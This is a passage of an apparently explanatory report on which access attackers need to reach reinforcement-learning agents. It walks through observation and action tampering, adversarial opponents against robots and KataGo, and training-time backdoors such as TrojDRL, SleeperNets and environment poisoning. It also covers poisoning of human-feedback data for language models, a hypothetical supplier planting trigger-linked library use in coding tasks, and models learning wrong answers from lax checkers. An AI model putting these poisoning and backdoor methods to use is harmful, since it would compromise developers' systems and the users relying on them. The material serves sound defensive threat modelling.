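| | Symbol | 0.62% | 0% | 0.61% | 0% |

The tampering rates are high partly because the attacks succeeded. The event-blinding attacker always chose a label that only identifies which empty room the agent is in. In Keys World, removing this label trapped the agent in the hallway for all 500 steps, so the label kept appearing and the attacker kept removing it. Nodari uses the share of altered labels to measure how easily a victim could detect the attack, but he assumed this relationship and did not test a detector.

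The attack's effect also depends on which transition the attacker blocks. In Cookie World, the attacker hid the agent's button press. When the attacker did this only once, the agent pressed the button again and succeeded. In Symbol World, each transition out of the start state belongs to one of nine possible instructions, so blocking one could affect only about a ninth of the episodes.

The most striking result comes from the single basic agent in Keys World, which failed in 66.4 per cent of episodes after the attacker altered 0.19 per cent of labels, or about one in 500. A thousand episodes are enough to measure that agent's failure rate to within about three percentage points, but testing one agent doesn't show how much agents differ. Under the same attack, the ten agents with reward shaping failed in only 4.3 per cent of episodes, even though the attacker altered more of their labels.

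The results also call for caution because the failure rate was exactly 66.40 per cent in eight tests that used different targets or timing rules. With 1,000 episodes in each test, chance alone would normally make the rates differ by a point or two. The tests may have reused the same random starting conditions, in which case they do not confirm one another independently. Nodari acknowledges that the result has low statistical significance and presents it as a lead for further work.

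Nodari ruled out the machine's structure as a target partly because an attacker would need to know about the machine. The edge-blinding attack relaxes that assumption, since its attacker reads the machine's current state at every step. Nodari reclassifies the attack as grey-box but does not return to the excluded targets. Anyone who gives the attacker more knowledge or access should check the exclusions again, because someone who can read the machine's state from the agent's memory might also be able to change it.

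### Targets that Nodari did not test

The experiments show that an attacker who controls the labels can make well-trained agents fail, and that the damage varies widely with the task, the agent and the timing. They do not measure how hard it is to gain that control, because the attacker already has it at the start of every test.

They also provide no evidence that an attacker could not use the excluded routes. Nodari never gave an attacker access to the stored reward machine or to the rewards of an agent that was still learning, so even if attacks through the labels made the agent fail every time, that would not show that the labels are the system's weakest point.

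The definitions suggest that the stored machine could be easier to attack than the labels. In Cookie World, the attacker had to alter 73.4 per cent of labels to keep the machine in u₀. Deleting the transition from u₀ to u₁ in the stored machine would also keep it there and should cause the same failures. This would take a single edit and leave no false labels to detect. Whether an attacker could make that edit depends on how the operator protects the file.

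### Agents that allow for wrong labels

Nodari trained his agents on perfect labels, as was usual at the time. According to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), earlier work had largely ignored uncertainty about which events had occurred. Parac, Nodari and colleagues later allowed for this uncertainty in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) by giving the agent a probability for each machine state, so that one doubtful label does not commit it to a single state.

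The experiments used sensors that were right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. The method generally performed about as well as a correct handmade reward machine, while an older method that treated every label as correct did much worse when the sensors made errors. Longer tasks were harder, and with 80 per cent accuracy, agents could learn to visit three locations in order but performed much worse with five.

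The errors in these tests were random, and Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of each event depends only on its own sensor. An attacker who chooses when to interfere would break that assumption. In one of their examples, a grid of 108 squares has two coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has reached a coffee machine is only 65 per cent, because the machines are so rare that there is about one false alarm for every two correct reports. When the sensor does not report coffee, the probability falls to about 0.02 per cent. An agent that uses these figures would be suitably doubtful if an attacker injected a false report of coffee, but if the attacker suppressed a true one, the agent would be almost certain that it had not reached a machine.

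## Reinforcement learning in deployment: which routes need which access

A deployed agent has connections to the world other than labels. Suppose a city freezes the trained traffic-light agent's policy and runs the agent at a real junction. An attacker could alter the queue counts from the road sensors or the command to the lights, change what happens on the road, or copy the policy.

Demontis and colleagues use c(x) to mean that an attacker changes a signal x, and m(x) to mean that the attacker only monitors it. Analysts should record both the changed and the monitored signals for each attack, because attackers often monitor one signal to work out how to change another.

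### Altered observations

In the standard model of this attack, each time step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s), an allowed set of states around s.
3. The policy sees ŝ and chooses action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment responds to a from the true state s and moves to s′.

Researchers call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An attacker who wants the agent to do as badly as possible can push its expected return from state s down to

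V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to s′. The false state appears only inside π because the attacker changes the policy's input without changing the road.

Suppose the agent gives a green light to the longer queue, and the attacker can change each count by one car. If 10 cars are waiting to the north and 9 to the east, the attacker can report 9 and 10, and the shorter queue gets the green light. If the queues are 15 and 4, no allowed change affects the decision. The formula also includes future effects, so the attacker may steer traffic towards nearly equal queues, where a small change to the counts has the most effect.

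B(s), the set of false states that an attacker is assumed to be able to report when the true state is s, is an assumption about access. A proof that a policy performs well for every false state in B(s) gives no assurance against an attacker who can report a state outside that set, such as an empty road when a car is ahead.

Research on these attacks began in early 2017 with two reports, one by Behzadan and Munir and the other by Sandy Huang, Papernot and colleagues. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang's group attacked agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. Small changes to the screen image harmed all the agents, although two of the algorithms seemed to produce more resistant ones. The attacker knew the policy's parameters, but changes designed for one policy also disrupted others trained for the same game. Later that year, in *Delving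 into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song found such changes about ten times as effective as random noise.

Later defences have not solved the problem. Demontis and colleagues sort them into seven kinds, including adversarial training and detectors for altered inputs, and still describe reinforcement learning as highly vulnerable. Most defences also suit only one kind of attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested CAMP, a defence designed for altered observations, against an attacker who used other agents instead. The defended agent won only 6 per cent of its simulated battles, compared with 100 per cent without an attack. Parac and colleagues tested their 2026 agents only against random sensor errors.

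### Attackers who eavesdrop

A black-box attacker who wants to train a substitute agent needs access to the environment, which the owner may keep private. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) removed this requirement in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attackers cannot practise in the environment and instead learn by watching the agent at work.

All of these attackers see the game's frames. They differ in what else they can see, which determines the kind of model they can train:

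| Also sees | Model the attacker trains | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Predicts the next frame | Generally weaker than with a substitute agent, but about equal in the game Breakout |
| Rewards | Predicts future reward | Usually needs larger changes to the frames |
| Actions | Predicts the agent's next action | Comparable to a substitute agent in all four games |
| Rewards and actions | Any of these, plus a way to pick the most damaging moments | Better than attacking at random moments, but weaker than timing based on a substitute agent |

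Inkawhich and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the environment private gives little protection if outsiders can see what the agent does. Small amounts of random noise already harmed ordinary agents, so the researchers tested agents that had trained with such noise. This makes it more likely that the attacks succeeded because of their design and not just because they added noise. Each result is an average over only ten episodes.

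These "snooping" attackers monitor actions and rewards, but they also intercept and alter the frames. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which runs the agent and returns commands on a separate channel. Encrypting the commands would stop the attacker from learning to predict actions, but it would not prevent the frame-prediction attack. To rule out both attacks, the operator has to stop anyone from altering the camera feed.

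### Actions and the environment

An attacker who controls the link between the policy and the traffic lights can turn the wrong lights green even if the policy outputs the correct action every time. Making the policy more robust to false observations would not prevent this. Demontis and colleagues list the connection between controller and actuator among a self-driving car's internal links, so it belongs on the diagram as a separate data flow. In the energy-trading case, blocking a bot's orders would be an attack of this kind.

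Access to actions is so powerful that an analyst should look for its simplest use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) criticises an attack by Lan and colleagues on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The attack adds two carefully chosen moves to the board so that KataGo then plays badly. The paper points out that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

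An attacker who changes the environment needs no access to the agent's data or commands. Someone could park a van over a road sensor, and the sensor would correctly report a vehicle that never moves. Signing the sensor's messages would not stop this because the messages are genuine. The attacker can do only what is physically possible. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) explains that other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera sees, but they cannot alter chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

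### Opponents that confuse a policy

Gleave and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this limited influence by controlling another agent in the same environment. They used two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the robots for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker could play against a robot (the victim) as often as necessary but could not see its parameters or change its data.

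In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the attacker's blocker won 86 per cent. The attacker's blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of these games, although it did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78 per cent. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the blocker. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

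The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than a normal opponent did.

The attacker also did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controlled only 15 of the numbers the victim observed, instead of 24. But simple observations aren't enough to rule out the route. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents were still vulnerable when they had few inputs and could see the whole state of the environment.

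These attacks are possible even if nobody can tamper with observations. In the formal model, this means B(s) contains only s, so the policy always sees the truth. But the next state depends on both players:

s′ ~ T(s, a_attacker, a_victim), with a_victim ~ π(· | s)

The attacker can therefore choose actions that lead to true states in which the victim plays badly. The assumption that "the attacker cannot alter observations" rules out tampering with the data, but the attacker can still use the observation channel because the victim observes the attacker's behaviour.

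The formula also shows how freezing a policy can help an attacker. A frozen victim is a fixed part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find its weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The assumption that the agent no longer learns after release is a good reason to rule out poisoning it through its experience, but it also means that any weakness an attacker finds will probably remain exploitable.

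Training the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first. It used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it. The defence may therefore have removed the original confusion while leaving the runner easy to beat by physical contact.

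### KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it.

The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and in real games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

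The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and used only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the new rule, found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the stones. The attacker played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

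Searching further ahead reduced the problem but did not solve it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, and 72 per cent when it examined 10 million. The second figure comes from only 50 games. At that setting, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Hiding the network would not rule out this attack either, because an attacker can develop a strategy on an open program and try it on a closed one. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. The computer attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against.

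### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with these rings. The original attacker then won almost no games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

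| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Original attack with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
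| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack led KataGo to give away two stones and then blocked the recapture with a rule against repeating earlier positions. The other attacks all used rings instead, with differences that a human would barely notice.

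The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker was almost useless when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But the ninth-round attacker won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched far more positions, and its training took about a quarter as much computing as KataGo's. The rows do not rank the defences fairly, because the attackers and the amount of search differ. The newest version Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so the figures may not apply to later versions.

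Every defence worked well against attacks that KataGo had already encountered. Finding new attacks to train against took much more computing than blocking known ones. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. An agent's win over an earlier attacker is therefore weak evidence for ruling out the route. The team needs to train a new attacker against the finished agent.

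### Neutral bystanders

A team might respond by keeping opponents out. A delivery robot has no opponent, for example, so a company could reasonably exclude attacks that need one. Peng and colleagues tried to attack agents without joining their task, by controlling neutral agents such as a car that shares the victim's road but is neither its partner nor its rival.

| Assumption dropped | What the attacker uses instead |
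|---|---|
| Can manipulate the environment or someone else's agents | The ordinary movements of the attacker's own agents |
| Takes part in the victim's task | Neutral agents in the same space |
| Knows the victim's rewards | Signs of failure, such as damage to the victim or delay to its task |
| Sees the whole environment at every step | A partial view, and a neural network that estimates how well the attack is going |

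The neural network learns from the result of each episode. Its estimates for the individual steps must add up to a score that depends on whether the victim failed, so the attacker can use them to tell which steps helped.

In four battles in the computer game StarCraft II, the victims' win rates fell from between 95 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent. The victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent on a simulated highway and from 72 to 28 per cent at an intersection. The attack was no weaker without the full view. On one map, attackers that used the estimated scores reduced the victims' win rate by 80 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent for a traditional method.

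These results do not show how much of the damage comes from confusing the victim. Three cars that block a highway would also delay a careful human driver, and comparing "attack" with "no attack" cannot separate confusion from obstruction. Gleave and colleagues separated the two by testing a blinded runner.

The attack still makes several demanding assumptions. The attacker must be free to place neutral agents in the environment, the other agents must have fixed policies, and the attacker must learn the outcome and the victims' condition after each episode. Training took about two million episodes on one map. An attacker could not run that many episodes on a real highway, so they would need a good simulator containing a copy of the victim.

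Defending the victims was difficult. On another map, retraining the victims raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player contests, kept the victims' win rate at 82 per cent in a simple battle, but the rate fell to 38 per cent after the attackers retrained.

### Copying the policy

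Many of these attacks are easier if the attacker has a copy of the victim to practise on. Behzadan and Munir describe a way for attackers who can query the policy to build one, using a mix of artificial examples and real ones collected by watching the system at work.

An attacker who cannot send inputs may still be able to watch the agent and train a model that copies it. The action-predicting model in the experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues is such a copy, since it learns what the agent does in each situation. The attacker needs to see both the agent's observations and its actions, and at a road junction both are visible from the pavement.

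Collecting enough examples by watching an agent can be slow. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each model for 2.5 million iterations and collected fresh examples as they went. If an iteration means one batch of 64 examples, training each model used about 5.3 million of the agent's decisions. A traffic-light agent that decides every five seconds would take about ten months to make that many. A simpler policy might need far fewer, and someone who could watch 100 junctions running the same policy would need only a few days.

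A copy made this way may also be incomplete, because an observer at a well-run junction rarely sees how the agent handles a severe jam. Inkawhich and colleagues judged their copies by the attacks those copies made possible. This test is enough to show that watching an agent can support an attack, but a competitor who wants to sell a stolen policy would need a copy that performs well.

### Access and exclusions for each route

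A team can use the last column below as a list of claims to check. In open settings such as roads and markets, the claims about the environment and other agents will often be false.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Assumption that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Alter observations | Ability to change data at the sensor or on its way to the policy | Nobody can change the data at any point before the policy reads it |
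| Alter actions | Ability to change or block commands on their way to the equipment | Nobody can change or block commands after the policy issues them |
| Change the environment | Ability to affect what the sensors measure, often just by being there | Outsiders cannot affect anything the agent observes |
| Play as an opponent | A place in the task, and either a similar agent to practise on or a known winning strategy | Only trusted parties can take part |
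| Interfere as a bystander | Permission to put agents in the shared space, and a realistic way to practise | Only trusted parties can enter the space |
| Copy the policy | Ability to send it inputs and see its answers, to watch both its observations and actions, or to read its stored file | Outsiders cannot query the policy, match its actions to its observations or read the file |

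## Reinforcement learning in training: which routes need which access

All the routes above start from a trained agent. An attacker who can reach the agent during training has further routes. Nodari rules out all of these by assuming that the attacker has access only after deployment.

### Six routes behind one assumption

"No access during training" sounds like a single claim about a locked computer room. For an agent such as the one that runs the traffic lights, it covers at least six claims about different people:

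| Route | What the attacker changes | Who might have the access |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The number the agent receives after each action | Anyone who can alter the reward program or the data it reads |
| Environment dynamics | How the environment responds, such as how fast simulated cars brake | Whoever edits the simulator's settings, or other drivers if the agent trains on real streets |
| Stored experience | Saved observations, actions and rewards | Anyone who can write to the files or memory that hold them |
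| Simulators and libraries | The code that produces or stores the experience | The outside programmers who maintain it |
| Outsourced training | Any part of the training, including the finished policy | The contractor and its staff |
| Human preference data | People's judgements about which behaviour is better | The people who judge, and whoever collects their answers |

A firewall helps protect rewards and stored experience on the company's own computers. It does little to stop attacks through the contractor, the library or the human judges, because the company allows input from these sources through it.

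The access each route needs also depends on the system's design. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Nanyang Technological University, points out that some robots work out their rewards from built-in sensors, so an outsider has no reward signal to edit. The outsider may still be able to change what the sensors measure. If the traffic-light agent trains on a real junction, a van parked over a road sensor also lowers its reward.

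Stored experience matters most when an agent learns entirely from saved records. Xu describes an attack by Ma and colleagues that made such an agent learn a chosen policy by slightly changing the recorded rewards. The attacker had to read the original records and know the learning algorithm. Shared datasets make this access easier to get. Vyas reports in a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that an attack called BAFFLE planted backdoors through such datasets and that further training on clean data did not remove them.

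### TrojDRL's two attackers

A backdoor suits an attacker who expects the victim to test the agent, because the agent performs normally until the trigger appears. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted what they believe were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement-learning agents, whose policies are neural networks. The agents played six Atari games, and the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen.

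The "strong" attacker is a contractor who trains the agent for a client and can change its observations, actions and rewards. The "weak" attacker supplies a tampered environment to a client who runs the training. This attacker can change observations and rewards but not actions, and the client can watch the whole process.

Both want the agent to take one chosen action whenever it sees the patch. The attack works as follows:

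1. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to an observation.
2. The strong attacker forces the chosen action on half of these steps and some other action on the rest. The weak attacker waits to see what the agent does.
3. The attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent took the chosen action and to −1 if it took any other.

These rewards stay within the normal range, so a client who checked only for unusually large values would find none. In an untargeted version, the attacker picks a random action on each patched step and always rewards it, which teaches the agent to act erratically.

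For the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training observations (0.025 per cent) was enough. The agents then took the chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present. In the game Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing a ball, Kiourti and colleagues measured how long each agent survived:

| Agent in Breakout | Average steps before losing a life, with the patch | Without the patch |
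|---|---|---|
| Trained by the strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Trained in the weak attacker's environment | 26 | 621 |
| Trained with the untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Normal | 723 | 613 |

About 20 steps pass between hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents tended to miss at about the first opportunity. Without the patch, the differences between agents are small compared with the variation between games.

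Losing control over actions therefore barely weakened the attack in Breakout. A team could not rule out backdoors just because "outsiders cannot choose the agent's actions", since this route does not require that control.

The strong attacker is also weaker than a real dishonest contractor. Kiourti and colleagues assume that neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the network's structure. A contractor who runs the training could change both or return a different policy, so the attack's success under these limits understates the risk of outsourcing training.

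The defences a client can use also depend on who does the training. Two of the defences that Kiourti and colleagues considered look for poisoned examples in the training data, and a dishonest contractor would not hand that data over. When they tried one of these, activation clustering, on their own agent, it failed to separate the few poisoned observations from the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which needs only the finished model, recovered something close to the patch after a targeted attack but not after an untargeted one.

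### Rewriting an episode after it ends

The weak attack works less well outside Atari. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, attribute this to its fixed rewards, which do not depend on what happens next. Suppose an agent sees the trigger and can either take the attacker's chosen action, which ends the episode, or drive on to a state worth 10. The attacker sets the reward at +1 for the chosen action and −1 for driving on. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving on is still worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger.

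Rathbun and colleagues solve this by subtracting the future from the reward. On a step with the trigger, the attacker replaces the reward with

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where a⁺ is the chosen action, the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. When the agent adds the discounted future back in, that value cancels. In the example, driving on is now worth 0 − 9 + 9 = 0, and the chosen action is worth 1.

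The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before the trigger. Otherwise the agent might learn to seek or avoid the places where triggers appeared, and its ordinary behaviour would change. With both corrections, the best policy always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and otherwise matches the best policy without an attack. The proof assumes that the attacker knows every state's exact value and that the trigger never appears naturally.

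A real attacker has to estimate those values. The SleeperNets attacker has broken into the training machine, lets each episode finish, adds up the rewards that followed each step and then rewrites a few steps before the agent learns from them. Rathbun and colleagues compared this with a version of TrojDRL that leaves actions alone:

| Environment | SleeperNets: attack success | SleeperNets: normal performance kept | TrojDRL: attack success | TrojDRL: normal performance kept |
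|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a highway | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Simulated robot car | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the table shows the better of two reward settings for each attack. Both methods succeeded easily on the two Atari games, Breakout and Qbert, so results from Atari alone would have exaggerated how much a tampered environment can achieve with fixed rewards.

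The share of data that the attacker needs also varies. Rathbun and colleagues claim poisoning rates below 0.05 per cent, but their attack used budgets of 0.25 to 0.5 per cent in the highway environment. TrojDRL needed 2.5 per cent there to pass 90 per cent success, and the agent's normal performance fell by 11 per cent. The lowest rate, 0.0006 per cent in Bitcoin trading, came from poisoning only while the backdoor was not fully reliable. This requires the attacker to keep testing the agent during training, which is an extra kind of access.

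SleeperNets changes the same two signals as the weak attacker, observations and rewards, but does so after the episode ends. The supplier of an environment normally cannot do this, because it sends each reward as it occurs and cannot take it back. A threat model that lists only the altered signals would not show this difference. Vyas adds that an attacker using SleeperNets needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each state. Rathbun and colleagues list no such requirement, and their algorithm uses only the recorded episode.

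Rathbun and colleagues consider the attack's main limitation to be that its corrections to the reward can be very large, so a developer who scans for outliers might notice them. They also recommend isolating training systems, which would work against a break-in but not against a contractor who owns the training system.

### A defence that expects unusual triggers

A client who cannot inspect the training might try to make the finished agent safe. Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee, and Vyas examines the assumptions behind it.

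The defender runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and records its observations. The defender then uses a standard statistical method to find the directions in which those observations mostly vary, which together form a "safe subspace". The defence projects every later observation onto that subspace before the policy receives it, which removes any part that lies outside it. In Breakout, for example, this would remove a patch in a corner that is normally blank.

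The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. In normal operation, observations vary little outside the safe subspace.
2. The backdoored policy is smooth, so a small change in what it sees causes only a small change in what it does.
3. The trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and is limited in size.

The first two describe ordinary observations and ordinary neural networks, while the third describes a choice the attacker makes. Vyas therefore proposes "in-distribution" triggers, made from things the agent sees in normal operation. For the traffic-light agent, one might be queues of exactly 7, 3, 7 and 3 cars. Such a trigger lies inside the safe subspace, so the projection does not remove it.

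Vyas proposes monitoring the network's internal activity instead of its inputs. In a simple grid world, classifiers that read this activity scored up to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of triggered from normal observations and 0.5 means guessing. An attacker who knew about the detector might train the backdoor to avoid it, so this result also depends on what the attacker knows.

### Does the attacker have to be all-powerful?

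Many people doubt that training attacks matter much in practice. The objection, as Xu describes it, is that published attacks assume an "omnipotent attacker" who can rewrite the agent's rewards or memory and knows its learning algorithm, policy and environment, and that few real attackers have all that, so the threat to real systems is limited. Nodari's remark about firewalls is a version of the same argument.

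Xu accepts this criticism of earlier work and responds by considering weaker attackers, who can change only physical settings of the training environment, such as friction, slope or wind. They never touch the agent's observations, rewards or memory. The agent learns the wrong policy from a real but altered environment.

The first version still assumes that the attacker fully knows how the environment works. In a small grid world with hills, the attacker reshaped the ground until the agent preferred a chosen path. The attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 85 and 40 per cent for two methods that altered rewards. It also worked on agents whose learning algorithms the attacker did not know, because the attacker could practise on a different agent first.

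In the second version, the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the rules of the environment. One neural network takes in the agent's states and actions and summarises its learning progress, and a second network uses the summary to choose the next change. Xu tested this on a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. The attacker taught the craft to hover beside one flag instead by changing the wind every 80 episodes. This took two rounds of changes against one common learning algorithm and three against another. A third algorithm resisted for ten rounds against strategies that the attacker had learned on other agents.

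This shows that an attacker does not need detailed knowledge but still needs considerable access. The attacker has to watch the victim train, change its environment repeatedly, and practise beforehand. In the grid world, learning the attack took 300 to 800 practice episodes, depending on how heavily Xu penalised changes to the environment. The finished attacks altered 40 to 54 per cent of the grid's settings. A developer who compared the simulator's settings with a saved copy would notice this immediately, but Xu assumes that the victim suspects nothing and carries on training.

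This attack has no trigger, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent after release. The lack of a trigger also means the bad policy is always visible. A developer who tested the spacecraft in normal wind would see that it did not land, whereas an agent with a backdoor would pass the same test.

Vyas also considers the usual assumptions unrealistic and reduces them in another way. One attack hides in the rollout buffer, which stores recent experience until the agent learns from it. Developers often get this component from a public library and seldom inspect it, so the attacker needs no access to the developer's own code. Two other attacks happen after training, so even perfectly isolating the training process would not rule them out. In one, the attacker edits the finished policy's weights before deployment. In the other, the attacker flips bits in the computer's memory while the agent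 is running. Vyas reports that the attacks got past leading defences, in tests limited to benchmark games and grid worlds.

| Attack | What the attacker must alter | What the attacker must see or know | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, strong | Observations, actions and rewards | The agent's actions | The client outsources training, and someone later shows the trigger |
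| Kiourti and colleagues, weak | Observations and rewards | The agent's actions | The client uses the attacker's environment, and someone later shows the trigger |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Observations and rewards, after each episode | The whole episode | The attacker is inside the training machine, and someone later shows the trigger |
| Xu, full knowledge | Environment settings | The environment's rules and the agent's behaviour | The victim does not notice repeated changes |
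| Xu, limited knowledge | Environment settings | The agent's states and actions | The same, and the attacker can practise first |
| Vyas, rollout buffer | One library component | How that component stores experience | The developer installs it, and someone later shows the trigger |

The objection is strongest against attackers who break in, and much weaker against contractors and suppliers. An intruder who controls the training machine could copy the policy or sabotage it outright, and would need a backdoor only to keep the damage hidden until later. But the client gives a contractor who trains the agent every power in the table, so calling such an attacker unrealistic amounts to trusting the contractor. A team may reasonably decide to trust the contractor, but it should record that decision as a trust assumption, not as a technical impossibility.

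### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with rewards based on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can influence training without access to the developer's computers, because the developer collects the rater's judgements and uses them in training.

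*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who adds that word to a request can get the model to comply. The attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive both reward model training and reinforcement learning. A much smaller share was enough to corrupt the reward model alone, so the reinforcement learning stage gave some protection.

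That protection depends on the training method. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker had to poison at least 4 per cent of the data to insert a backdoor under the standard reinforcement-learning method. Under direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, 0.5 per cent could be enough. A team that switched to this method would have to reconsider any route it had ruled out based on the 4 per cent figure.

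These percentages are more useful when a team converts them into numbers of people. Suppose 50 raters each supply 2 per cent of the comparisons. Passing a 5 per cent threshold would take three dishonest raters working together. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, a single rater has four times the necessary share. If the comparisons come from users who click on the answer they prefer, the team has to count accounts instead, as with the spam filter.

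An attacker can also target the reward model directly. Changing thousands of judgements takes many raters or a lot of work, but an attacker who can replace the reward model's file controls every later reward. A developer who downloads a reward model takes the same risk as one who starts from any other pretrained model.

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the raters with an automatic checker, which compares an answer with the correct one or runs a program against a set of tests. This removes the route through dishonest raters but adds one through whoever writes the checker. Even without an attacker, a model trained with a checker that accepts wrong answers learns to produce them.

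Some developers get whole training environments from other companies, including the tasks and the checker. Such a supplier has the same powers as TrojDRL's weak attacker, because it decides what the model sees and what reward it gets. For example, the supplier could put an unusual comment in 25 of 10,000 programming tasks and have the checker give full marks on those 25 only if the solution uses a code library that the supplier controls. The model might learn to use that library whenever it sees the comment, while its results on the other tasks stay normal.

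The 25 tasks are 0.25 per cent of the package, but the Atari results are a poor guide to whether that would be enough. The weak attacker can reward only what the agent already does. In the Atari game Breakout, there are four actions, so an untrained agent takes the one the attacker wants about a quarter of the time. A language model would hardly ever choose an obscure code library by accident. The supplier could mention the library in the task to make that choice more likely, but this would also make the attack easier to spot.

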